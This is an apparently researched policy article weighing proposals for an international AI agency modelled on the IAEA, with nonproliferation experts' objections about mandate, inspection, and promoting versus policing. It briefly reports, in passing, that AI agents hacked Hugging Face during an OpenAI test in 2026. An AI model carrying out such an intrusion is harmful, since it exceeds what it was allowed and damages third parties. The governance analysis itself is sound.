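# An IAEA for AI: objections from nuclear nonproliferation practitioners

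## What is being proposed, what the IAEA is, and who objects

An "IAEA for AI" is any proposed international agency for artificial intelligence modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA, based in Vienna, sends inspectors into nuclear plants to check that no one is moving nuclear material into weapons. Since 2023, company heads, UN officials and researchers have suggested that AI needs a similar agency. Some people who work on nuclear nonproliferation, the effort to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more states, think the comparison is poor. They object that the IAEA has a narrower mandate than its admirers suppose, that it promotes the technology it polices, and that its inspectors count a physical material that has no equivalent in software.

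The phrase "an IAEA for AI" causes some of the trouble, because people who support one may want quite different institutions. One may have inspectors in mind, and another a UN office that publishes standards.

### The proposals from 2023 to 2026

The usual wording of the idea comes from *Governance of superintelligence*, which OpenAI published in May 2023. In it, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of the company, wrote that the world would probably eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Any project above some threshold of capability or computing power would come under an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how developers deploy and secure what they build. The three wanted the authority to deal only with existential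 risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. This is the most specific of the well-known statements of the idea, though it is only about a paragraph long.

The following month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. In July, he told the Security Council that other possible models included the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets rules for air travel, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises research. These bodies have little in common with a nuclear inspectorate. In 2023, Guterres seems to have backed a new UN institution for AI while leaving open whether it would have inspectors.

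In 2024, an advisory body that Guterres had appointed published *Governing AI for Humanity*, which treated an institution with powers of verification and enforcement as something states might consider later, if the risks grew. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the report led instead to two lighter UN bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither has inspectors. The Panel assesses evidence, and the Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

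In 2025 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed three international bodies for AI. The first would be a joint research centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The second, similar to the IAEA, would monitor unsafe projects and deal with them. Above both would be some kind of technical UN, in which many countries would decide how to use the results. The inspectorate in this plan has a narrower job than the one OpenAI described, because the other two bodies would handle research and political decisions.

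The subject reached the top of the UN's agenda in September 2026. AI agents had hacked Hugging Face that summer during an OpenAI test, and in the week the General Assembly opened, the Scientific Panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) lists what followed. Twenty-two countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while US President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. By Aguirre's account, Altman's request was much milder than the one he had signed in 2023.

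A week earlier, a candidate to succeed Guterres had gone further and called for AI to be regulated as nuclear weapons are, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026), published on 16 September. She is Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian-Lebanese diplomat nominated by Tonga, and a former trade minister of Ecuador and ambassador to Washington. Her remarks, as carried in Lithuanian by Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), contain no design for an agency, and she thought the United States and China would have to agree on the regulation first. She has not led the IAEA. Another candidate, the Argentine diplomat Rafael Grossi, is its head and had been for six years when Arab News' *Who are the candidates running for UN secretary-general?* (2026) profiled the field. Neither looks likely to become secretary-general. In the Security Council's tenth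 straw poll, according to Enikos' *ΟΗΕ* (2026), Grossi had seven votes for and eight against, with three of the five veto-holding members among the eight, and A-Baki finished near the bottom.

The latest step is the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados co-hosted on 23 November 2026. There, Guterres asked member states to begin talks on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. According to allAfrica (2026), the framework would cover shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries to put these into practice. He wanted states to finish it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also urged support for an international initiative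 to keep frontier models under human control, and proposed regional pools of chips so that poorer countries would have some computing power of their own.

The framework is not an IAEA for AI. Before the summit, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, said, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Countries would use it to build their own safety systems. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), which quotes him, adds that the organisers planned no negotiated outcome and kept military uses of AI off the agenda. Guterres still made a weaker form of the nuclear comparison the day after the summit, when he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account. He asked for common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", in the words of Xinhua's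 *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), but left it to the talks to decide who would do the verifying and what right of entry they would have.

### Four jobs under one name

Proposals of this kind would give the agency up to four jobs, which are worth considering separately because an objection that rules out one may not apply to another.

Setting safety standards means agreeing on what developers must test for, how they must test, and what counts as a pass. Inspecting means sending people or instruments to check whether a developer or a state is doing what it declared. Restricting means forbidding some development, or allowing it only under licence. Sharing benefits means giving countries without an AI industry access to chips, models or training. Some of these jobs come up far more often than others in the statements above.

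| Statement | Standards | Inspection | Restriction | Sharing benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Yes | Yes, above a threshold | Yes, on deployment and security | Not part of the agency |
| Guterres, 2023 | Left open | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| Hassabis, 2025 | Not specified | Yes, of unsafe projects | Implied | Not this body's job |
| A-Baki, 2026 | Not specified | Not specified | Implied by the nuclear comparison | Not specified |
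| Bridgetown summit, 2026 | Yes | Independent evaluation, no inspectorate | Human control urged, no mechanism | Yes, shared chips |

The most detailed recent demands for restriction are not in these statements. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, wants companies to need a licence before they develop or release a system. He also wants a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all AI that improves itself. But he addresses these demands to each country separately, and a national licensing office could meet most of them without an international agency.

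Restriction also fits the nuclear comparison least well. The IAEA publishes safety standards, inspects nuclear facilities, and helps poorer members use nuclear technology. A separate treaty forbids most states from building a bomb.

### The agency and the treaty

US President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, and it was founded in 1957. Its statute reflects the hopes of that speech. The agency is to promote nuclear energy for peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure as far as it can that this does not further any military purpose. About 180 states are members, and they meet once a year in a General Conference. The 70th opened in Vienna on 14 September 2026 (Global Issues, *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification*, 2026).

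The Board of Governors makes most of the IAEA's important decisions between meetings of the General Conference. It has 35 member states. The outgoing Board picks some of them, chiefly the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the rest. The Board approves inspection agreements, considers inspectors' findings, and appoints the Director General with the General Conference's approval. Its members are governments and vote as governments, so the agency is not a body of independent scientists.

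The agency's staff work in six departments under the Director General, currently Grossi. The Department of Safeguards employs the inspectors. "Safeguards" is the agency's word for the inspections, records and measurements it uses to check that nuclear material does not go into weapons. The other departments handle work including nuclear power, reactor safety, and the use of radiation in medicine and farming. People who propose an IAEA for AI nearly always mean only the Department of Safeguards.

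Most of that department's work comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or Non-Proliferation Treaty, which states began to sign in 1968 and which took effect in 1970. The treaty allows the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France to keep nuclear weapons, and calls them nuclear-weapon states. All other members promise never to acquire such weapons and to sign an agreement with the IAEA that puts all nuclear material in their peaceful activities under safeguards. This comprehensive safeguards agreement follows a 1972 model text known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. In exchange, these states get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the other five to negotiate towards disarmament. The five do not have to accept comprehensive safeguards themselves, though all have voluntarily opened some civil sites to the IAEA. India, Israel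 and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

The agency is more than a decade older than the treaty, and inspected some plants before the treaty existed. But a proposal that copies only the agency leaves out the promise that gives its inspectors most of their work, and no such promise exists yet for AI.

### Compute, model weights and frontier AI

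An inspector of AI would need something to inspect, and two candidates come up again and again.

One is compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. To train a model, a developer runs a program that works through a very large amount of text or other data and repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers until the model's answers are good. Specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), do this arithmetic. The largest training runs keep tens of thousands of them busy for weeks or months in buildings that draw as much power as a town. Drafters ought to separate two senses of the word "compute". It can mean the chips themselves, which someone can count, or the total number of arithmetic operations that went into one model, which someone has to calculate from records. A rule that applies "above a compute threshold" usually uses the second sense.

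The other candidate is the model weights, the final numbers that training produces, saved as a file. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice a theft. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, while others keep them on their own servers and sell access.

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The models it covers are meant to change, which makes the term awkward to use in a treaty. A rule about plutonium can specify a number of kilograms and keep it for decades, but a rule about frontier AI requires somebody with the authority to keep updating which models it covers.

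### Who objects, and from what experience

Ian Stewart was among the first to object, in June 2023, less than three weeks after OpenAI's post. In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (Stewart 2023), he grants that the model looks reasonable "on the face of it" but argues that states act together only once they agree on what the threat is. He has run the Washington office of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute, and before that led a project at King's College London on how governments can stop the trade in goods for weapons programmes.

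Patricia Lewis and Yasmin Afina followed at the end of the same month. Lewis is a nuclear physicist by training. She directed VERTIC, a London organisation that studies how to verify treaties, then the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), and later the international security programme at Chatham House, the British foreign affairs institute. Afina is a researcher on security and technology at UNIDIR. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) call the IAEA extraordinarily successful at safeguards, with Iraq in the late 1980s as the exception, but they doubt that its methods would carry over to software.

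Vadim Kozyulin, a Russian political scientist, is chief researcher at the Diplomatic Academy of Russia's foreign ministry and previously worked on new military technologies at the PIR Center, a Moscow nonproliferation institute. In October 2026 he told the Russian news site Lenta.ru that an AI counterpart to the IAEA was unlikely because verification is practically impossible (*Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026). However, he was responding to calls for a comprehensive ban, and checking a ban is harder than checking sites that a state has declared.

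None of these four made a career as an IAEA inspector. They know verification as analysts, physicists and policy specialists, so they are good authorities on what the nuclear system can and cannot do, but less so on daily work inside a plant. The 2023 articles also predate the incidents that alarmed the General Assembly. Almost all of their material on nuclear inspection is still current, but their claims about the dangers of AI need to be reassessed.

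Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told a Russian state news agency in July 2026 that he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance. He asked how anyone could put developments in Russia, China and the United States into one bag and pretend to govern them. The headline of RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026) says he opposed global control of AI, which is stronger than his remarks in the article. He also called for common criteria, and for work with the leading companies to obtain certain minimum guarantees, much as the IAEA works with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. That leaves room for an agency of some sort. At the time, he was running for an office that any of those three governments could deny him. Still, he did not recommend the IAEA as a model in this interview, as its head might have been expected to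 do.

Defence scholars and AI governance researchers also take part in the argument, but with different expertise. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn are defence scholars who have both worked on emerging technology in the US Defense Department. They criticise the nuclear analogy as experts on how armed forces adopt new technology, and should not count as safeguards veterans. Akash Wasil is one of the AI governance researchers, who study the IAEA and other arms control bodies for methods that could be applied to AI.

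By contrast, iGlobenews' audio article *IAEA Safeguards* draws on safeguards experience to argue for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would independently verify national AI systems. The episode page doesn't name an author, so it would be rash to cite the piece as a former inspector's opinion.

Taking the disagreement one decision at a time is more useful to someone who has to draft or judge a proposal. The first decision is what the agency may do, because every later power depends on its mandate. The second is whether the body that polices AI should also promote it. The third is what inspectors would count, and whether chips can stand in for software if software can't be counted. The next two are how to search for anything undeclared and what happens after inspectors report a violation. The last decision, which makes sense only once the others are settled, is whether the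 IAEA was the right model or whether one of the institutions the critics prefer would do the job better.

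## Deciding what the agency may do: the IAEA's narrow mandate

The IAEA's mandate is narrow. People who want an AI agency to license, audit and restrict often assume that the IAEA already does all this for nuclear technology, but its inspectors look only for the use of nuclear material for bombs, and only where a state has signed an agreement that lets them in. Their powers come from both the agency's founding Statute and the safeguards agreements it has since signed with individual states, so a drafter who reads only the Statute will misunderstand those powers.

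### The Statute: strong powers over the agency's own projects

Under Article II of the IAEA Statute, the agency's duty to prevent military use covers only help that it provides, requests, supervises or controls. If a state builds a reactor on its own and fuels it with its own uranium, Article II does not require the agency to find out what the reactor's plutonium is for.

Article III goes further, but only when states request it. States that trade in nuclear goods can ask the agency to apply safeguards to the deal, and a state can ask for safeguards on any of its own nuclear activities. The article also lets the agency write safety standards, which bind the agency in its own operations and states in operations that use its help. The standards apply to other operations only if a state asks for them.

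Article XII gives the agency strong powers, but only over its own projects and arrangements whose parties have asked for safeguards. In those cases, it may examine the design of a reactor and approve or reject it, insist on health and safety measures, demand operating records, and require a state to deposit surplus plutonium with it. Its inspectors have "access at all times to all places and data", and to anyone whose job involves the safeguarded material. An AI agency with the same rights over data centres would be very powerful.

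The agency's most impressive powers are those of a supplier, who can refuse to hand over the goods. Von Knebel writes in *Case Study*, a history of IAEA safeguards that looks for lessons for AI, that the founders meant the agency to be a kind of broker for nuclear assistance and trade. It never did much of that business. The United States preferred to supply other countries directly, and in 1958 it accepted the safeguards of Euratom, the European nuclear community, as a substitute for the IAEA's. So the agency had few occasions to use these powers.

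An AI agency that handed out computing power could set conditions in the same way, and it might be able to do so through the shared pools of chips that participants proposed at Bridgetown. The conditions would apply to countries that need the chips, but not to the companies that already own most of them.

### The 1972 agreement: more material, fewer prohibitions

The Non-Proliferation Treaty changed who has to accept inspection. According to an IAEA account, a state without nuclear weapons that joins the treaty must open talks with the agency by the day it deposits its ratification and conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement within 18 months. The agreement's wording follows the IAEA's 1972 model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, or INFCIRC/153. Its safeguards extend to material the state controls abroad, and their "exclusive purpose" is to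 verify that none of the state's peaceful material goes into nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives.

Because of those two words, an inspector who notices a badly run reactor has no authority under the agreement to order repairs. The agency also cannot use safeguards to decide whether a country should have the reactor or how large it may be.

The 1972 text covers far more material than the Statute, but it forbids only explosive uses, whereas the Statute forbids any military use. A state may therefore take material out of safeguards for another military purpose, such as submarine fuel. It has to tell the agency how much material this involves, but the agency has no say over the activity and learns nothing classified about it. Anyone drafting an AI treaty faces a similar choice. A ban on all military AI is easy to write, but no major power seems likely to sign it. A ban on particular capabilities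 is more realistic, but it leaves a military exemption that could let a great deal of computing power escape monitoring.

Other clauses protect the inspected state. The agency must avoid hampering the state's economic and technological development, may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and must guard commercial secrets. The state can also object to an individual inspector, in which case the agency proposes someone else. Some of these clauses would suit AI developers well. For instance, a state can have inspectors study a sensitive design on its own premises, so that no copy leaves the country. A developer could ask for the same treatment of its model weights.

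The agreement lasts only as long as the state stays in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Even then, the agency cannot force a state to admit inspectors. On 26 June 2026, Grossi told reporters that an interim peace accord between the United States and Iran gave his inspectors access to Iranian sites. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reported that an Iranian deputy foreign minister had said two days earlier that there were no plans to admit them. Although Iran was already a party to the treaty, the agency still had to argue about access on the basis of a new political deal.

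### Licences, safety rules and arsenals

The IAEA does not license reactors. National regulators do, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the United States. Much of the confusion between these roles goes back to a single Senate hearing in May 2023. Senator Peter Welch observed there that nobody builds a nuclear reactor without a licence and drew the parallel with AI, according to Kamel (2024) in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*. Sam Altman, a witness at the hearing, named the creation of the IAEA as a successful precedent, writes Röhrlich, a historian of the agency at the University of Vienna, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) instead credits Altman with the idea of a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI, and credits Guterres with the idea of an IAEA for AI. These proposals are very different because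 a national commission can refuse a licence, which the IAEA has no power to do.

Safety work at the IAEA is mostly advice. A government can request an Integrated Regulatory Review Service mission, in which a team of foreign experts compares its nuclear regulator with the agency's standards. The IAEA says these missions strengthen national regulation while recognising that each country is responsible for its own safety. One team spent seven days in the United Kingdom on a follow-up mission at the British government's request. It had no power to close a plant, whatever it found. *IAEA finds UK nuclear regulation strong* (Shaw, 2024) reports that the team found strong regulation and a shortage of specialists in the industry.

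The IAEA does not limit existing arsenals. The five nuclear-weapon states can build more warheads without breaking any agreement with the agency. When Washington and Moscow agreed to cut their missiles, in treaties of 1987 and 1991, they checked each other's compliance themselves.

### Which states accept which inspections

The agency's rights depend on the kind of agreement a state has signed. The oldest kind, the item-specific agreement, follows a 1965 text that the agency extended in 1966 and 1968 (reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2026). It covers only what the parties list, such as one reactor and the fuel that a foreign supplier sold for it, and does not restrict what the state does with an unlisted reactor next door.

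| Arrangement | Which states | What inspectors may check |
|---|---|---|
| Item-specific agreement | India, Israel and Pakistan | Only the material, plants and equipment that the agreement lists |
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement | States without nuclear weapons that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty or a regional nuclear-weapon-free zone | All nuclear material in peaceful activities |
| Small quantities protocol, added to a comprehensive agreement | States with little or no nuclear material | The same material, with fewer checks |
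| Voluntary-offer agreement | The United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France | Civil material that the state has offered and has not withdrawn |

About 178 states have comprehensive agreements by von Knebel's count, which is a few years old. More than 120 had also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. The small quantities protocol spares a country with a few grams of uranium in a university laboratory the expense of a full inspection system. A similar arrangement would be attractive for an AI agency, since most countries have no frontier developers and would resent paying for inspections that find nothing. But states had to tighten the nuclear protocol in 2005. Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues (2019), in *IAEA Safeguards: Staying Ahead of the Game*, count that revision among the more successful efforts to strengthen safeguards.

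### An inspectorate for everyone except the leaders

The table points to what is probably the most serious objection to the IAEA as a model, which is that it inspects states that have given up nuclear weapons intrusively, while nuclear-armed states choose what to show inspectors. In AI, the companies with the most capable models are in the United States and China. An agency that copied the nuclear arrangement would inspect countries such as Brazil and Norway thoroughly but could visit American and Chinese data centres only when invited.

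Hardly anyone who asks for an IAEA for AI wants that. The threshold in OpenAI's 2023 post, for example, would bring in the leaders first. The IAEA success that Afina and Lewis praise, and that Stewart also acknowledges, has mostly been with governments that had already promised not to build a bomb, so it is very little evidence of how the United States or China would behave with inspectors inside their most valuable laboratories.

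The voluntary offers give defenders of the model some support. Von Knebel concludes that when a leader like the United States accepts inspection, it shows other countries that they can accept oversight without losing their competitive position. An American or Chinese offer to open one large data centre could show the same for AI, and it would give inspectors somewhere to practise. But it would not restrain either country, because the offering state decides which facilities to leave off the list.

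Another possible reply is to accept the inequality and design a system that accommodates it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI, describes one such plan, which Emery-Xu and colleagues call "NPT+". A limited number of states would have advanced AI, under agreed norms for its use, and would share the benefits with the rest. This is at least consistent with how the nuclear system works, but the plan's proponents acknowledge that it would invite the complaint non-nuclear states have made for decades, that a club of advanced countries keeps the technology for itself.

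### States sign, companies build

Private companies are the other difficulty, because the agency's agreements are with states. A company that obstructs an inspector has to answer to its own government, and the agency then takes up the matter with that government. Wasil, writing in Lawfare, is therefore imprecise in describing the IAEA as one of the main bodies that ensure companies do not violate international agreements.

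Hatz finds that authors regularly cite the leading role of private industry as a difference between AI and early nuclear technology. On its own, this is a weaker objection than it sounds. The 1972 text applies to peaceful nuclear activities under a state's jurisdiction regardless of who owns the plant, and IAEA inspectors have long visited reactors owned by private utilities, for example in Japan. The arrangement requires a national law that obliges owners to keep records and admit inspectors. It also offers a way to deal with companies that train models abroad, because a state's duty extends to activities under its control anywhere.

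The harder problem is that AI developers know more about their technology than governments do. When the nuclear powers set up the IAEA in 1957, governments owned most of the dangerous technology and employed the people who understood it. Few governments today could check a frontier developer's account of its own model without that developer's help. OpenAI's plan reflected this. According to Quartz, it was to start with companies drawing up a list of requirements for countries to implement. Rosatom, Grossi's model for dealing with AI companies, belongs to the Russian state, which can commit it to an agreement by signing one. The US government would need legislation, or at least a contract, to commit OpenAI.

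A state's commitments would also have to cover more than AI developers. In the version Brundage describes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, the agency would have access to the supply chains for AI chips so that it could locate the biggest data centres and inspect them. This would involve chipmakers and cloud companies, often in different countries from the developer, and each of those countries would have to sign an agreement.

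### Without a treaty, little to verify

An inspector can report a breach only if the state has made a promise, and for AI there is none yet. An inspector at a data centre could count the chips and read the logs but would have no basis for calling a very large training run a violation.

The IAEA worked without the Non-Proliferation Treaty for its first thirteen years. It first applied safeguards in 1959, to uranium that Canada was selling to Japan, and during the 1960s more countries asked it to watch over material and plants they had bought from one another. In these cases the agency was checking a promise that the buyer had made as a condition of sale. An AI agency could start in the same way, by checking that the buyer of a shipment of chips keeps to the terms of the contract, which is a real job but a far smaller one than supervising the development of superintelligence.

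The agency's official history, published in 1997 by its former official David Fischer, concludes that for nearly forty years after 1957 the IAEA was "essentially irrelevant to the nuclear arms race". The economics blog Marginal Revolution's *How effective was the IAEA?* quoted this in response to OpenAI's proposal. The arms race was between states that already had the bomb, and no one had given the agency the power to interfere with it. Its record on slowing the spread of nuclear weapons to other states is a good deal better. For AI, though, the arms race is what worries people most. Those who fear that American and Chinese developers are rushing each other into building something dangerous cannot take much comfort from an institution that had no influence on the nuclear equivalent.

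The IAEA's narrow mandate was what its negotiators could get. The United States had proposed a stronger body in 1946 with the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international authority control of the raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz summarises, attribute this to a belief in Moscow that the plan would make American dominance permanent. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both had an interest in keeping other states from acquiring nuclear weapons. On this view, a comparable AI treaty will have to wait until the major powers share some idea of what stability in AI would be. Röhrlich similarly says of the nuclear system as a whole that governments adopted the instruments they were willing to accept, which were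 not the most foolproof ones available.

### Belfield's reply: separate the agency from the treaty

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives the most developed answer to these objections. It divides the work among four institutions instead of assigning it all to one agency.

Belfield's proposal starts with national regulation. A developer would notify its government before any training run above a threshold of about 10^26 arithmetic operations, and might eventually need the government's approval. Auditors would receive usage reports from large data centres, and regulators would decide whether a finished model was safe to release. An International AI Agency, Belfield's IAEA for AI, would then harmonise these national rules, monitor whether countries enforce them, and help spread AI's benefits. A Secure Chips Agreement, the equivalent of the Non-Proliferation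 Treaty, would let a country import advanced chips only if the agency had certified its regulation. The United States and its allies could also carry out frontier training runs together in a public-private partnership.

This is a better reading of the nuclear system than most proposals offer. It leaves licensing to governments, as the nuclear system does, and makes the missing promise a condition of importing chips. Belfield also addresses private companies, arguing that the regime would need to watch only the five to ten largest developers. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three suppliers, whereas each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear exporters' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

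The plan has the same weak point as the nuclear system, because a threat to withhold chips works best on countries that have to import them. It would put the least pressure on the United States, whose export controls the agreement would build on, and less pressure on China as China's chip industry improves. When Belfield wrote, a US executive order required developers to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which leaves the plan without its first institution in the country where it matters most.

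Belfield expects the agency to grow gradually, as the IAEA did, and the history partly supports him. The system that the IAEA's Board approved in 1961 applied to reactors below 100 megawatts of thermal output and to small research facilities, so inspectors learned their job at sites where a mistake would have done limited harm. The Board extended the system to reactors of all sizes in 1965, and by 1968 it covered plants that make nuclear fuel or separate plutonium from used fuel. The first comprehensive agreement, with Finland, took effect in 1972.

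This history is less encouraging for AI. States joined the system of the 1960s voluntarily, one deal at a time, and the great expansion after 1970 came from the treaty, not from the gradual growth of the inspectorate. AI is also developing much faster. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-2, a model from only four years before, and another increase of that size is possible by 2030. An agency that needed eleven years to get from small reactors to a comprehensive agreement would have missed most of this growth. Belfield's sequence does start gently, with tests by national institutes and a check that companies have published the safety policies they promised, and only later sends auditors into data centres. But it deals with the largest models from the beginning, and AI has no obvious counterpart to the small reactor, where inspectors could practise while the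 stakes were low.

### The agency's safety work as a precedent

IAEA safeguards do not test whether power stations are safe, though Belfield sometimes writes as if they did. The agency's safety work may be the closer precedent for part of what an AI agency would do. That work needs no list of forbidden activities, and it assumes that the operator wants to avoid accidents. This description fits the Hugging Face incident of summer 2026 fairly well, and an inspector trained to find a secret weapons programme would have had little to contribute there.

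Hatz lists a 2024 paper by Cha among those that use the IAEA as a case study, in this instance for lessons from its nuclear safety rules. Hatz also cites it for two caveats, that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material and that private industry leads in AI. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is more positive about the agency's nuclear safety system and proposes it as a blueprint for AI. That system includes the Convention on Nuclear Safety, whose members submit to peer review by other members. The paper also credits the system with rigorous inspections and a measure of enforceability. That seems too generous, because safety teams visit by invitation and issue recommendations. Peer review probably works well with regulators who want to improve, but it would do little to stop a developer that knowingly accepts the risks to stay ahead of a competitor.

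### A worked example

Suppose a draft proposal has three articles. The first requires developers to obtain a licence from the new agency before any training run above 10^26 operations. The second requires the agency's auditors to test each finished model for safety. The third caps all training runs at 10^28 operations until the agency's board raises the limit. The preamble cites the IAEA as the template for the agency.

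| What the agency would do | Does the IAEA have this power? | What the draft still needs |
|---|---|---|
| License training runs | No. It approves designs only for its own projects or on request | National licensing laws, or a treaty that hands the decision to the agency |
| Write safety standards | Yes, but they do not bind states in their own operations | Nothing, if they are advice. A treaty or national laws, if they are to bind |
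| Audit models for safety | Only by invitation | A duty on states to admit auditors, and laws that make companies give them access |
| Cap the size of training runs | No | A separate treaty that includes the United States and China |
| Check that states respect the cap | Yes, in the sense that it verifies a promise made in another treaty | The cap treaty first, then an inspection agreement with each state |

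The drafters should probably drop the licensing article. It would require governments to give up a decision that they have never given up for reactors. National regulators could instead issue the licences while the agency checked their work, as Belfield suggests. Safety audits could begin almost at once if they were done by invitation, as in nuclear practice, but the drafters would have to admit that a developer with something to hide need not invite anyone.

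The cap would take the most work. Guterres said in September 2026 that voluntary pauses will not solve the problem if they are isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Inspectors would make a cap verifiable, but only a treaty that binds the leaders in AI would keep it from being isolated and unevenly applied. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor guide for this because it restrains everyone except the leaders.

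The drafters would also have to decide who may change the compute limits. Belfield projects that the largest training run could use about 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030, 20 times the cap and 2,000 times the licensing threshold. Under Article XX of the IAEA's Statute, the Board of Governors can add to the list of controlled materials without amending the Statute, a slow process that requires a two-thirds vote and then acceptance by two-thirds of the members. But under the 1972 model agreement, an addition takes effect in a state only once that state accepts it. If an AI treaty had the same rule, the United States or China could hold up tighter limits on its own developers.

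A drafter can test any proposal of this kind by checking each power it would give the agency. For each one, the draft should identify the document that would oblige a state to allow it, and say whether the United States and China would have to sign that document. If the only such document is the agency's own statute, the IAEA's example suggests that the agency will be able to publish standards, attach conditions to its own help, and visit those who invite it.

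## Deciding whether one agency should both promote and police

The IAEA can attach conditions to its help because its founders expected help to be a large part of its work. States would get reactors, fuel and training in return for letting inspectors in. The agency therefore both promotes and polices nuclear technology, which some nonproliferation specialists consider the founding mistake of the nuclear system. Whether an IAEA for AI should copy this arrangement depends partly on whether it would have anything to offer states in return.

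### The bargain of 1953

In his *Atoms for Peace Speech* to the UN General Assembly, Eisenhower (1953) asked the governments "principally involved" to give some of their uranium and bomb material to a new international agency, which would distribute it for peaceful uses such as electricity in poor countries. Four months earlier, the Soviet Union had tested a bomb about 20 times as powerful as its first.

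The offer also had a military purpose, according to NuclearPolicy101's lecture notes *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021). The United States had far more bomb material than the Soviet Union and could spare some, while large Soviet contributions would delay the day when Moscow could destroy the hundred largest American cities. Keeping the bomb from other countries was a lesser concern. The two powers never made the joint contributions that might have limited their arsenals, but the part of the plan that spread reactors went ahead.

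Congress changed the law in 1954 to let American companies export nuclear technology to countries that promised not to make weapons with it. Within a year or so of the Atoms for Peace speech, the US government had begun training foreign scientists, declassified hundreds of studies, and signed cooperation agreements with more than two dozen countries, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*.

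In private talks in Moscow in March 1954, Soviet diplomats asked how the United States could slow the spread of nuclear weapons by helping countries build power reactors, which produce plutonium. A State Department study suggested that the new agency itself run the plants that enrich uranium and separate plutonium, so that developing countries would not need their own. In 1956, the US negotiator James Wadsworth proposed that countries receiving help with power reactors surrender their used fuel to the agency. India, the Soviet Union and several developing countries objected. The US government told Wadsworth to give way, partly because it did not want to lose the agency altogether.

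The Non-Proliferation Treaty later made the exchange binding. Article III imposes the duty to accept safeguards. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to share equipment, materials and information as fully as possible. A state that accepts inspectors can therefore claim that it is owed nuclear technology. An Arms Control Association article describes Article IV as an attempt to enshrine the goal of Atoms for Peace.

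### Sokolski's objection

Henry Sokolski has probably made the fullest case against this arrangement. He was deputy for nonproliferation policy in the US Defense Department under the first President Bush and now runs the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center. *The Curious Endurance of Atoms for Peace* (Sokolski 2024) argues that peaceful nuclear plants can serve as "bomb starter kits". A country that builds a power reactor gets trained engineers, used fuel that contains plutonium, and a respectable reason to buy more equipment, which together bring it much closer to a bomb.

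To support this, he lists France, Russia, Britain and India as countries that made bombs with the help of power plants they called peaceful, and South Africa, Iraq, Sweden, Italy, Taiwan, South Korea, Brazil and Argentina as countries that tried to. The list shows that civil plants can serve a weapons programme. It is weaker evidence against Eisenhower's policy, since the Soviet Union and Britain had both tested bombs before Eisenhower gave the speech.

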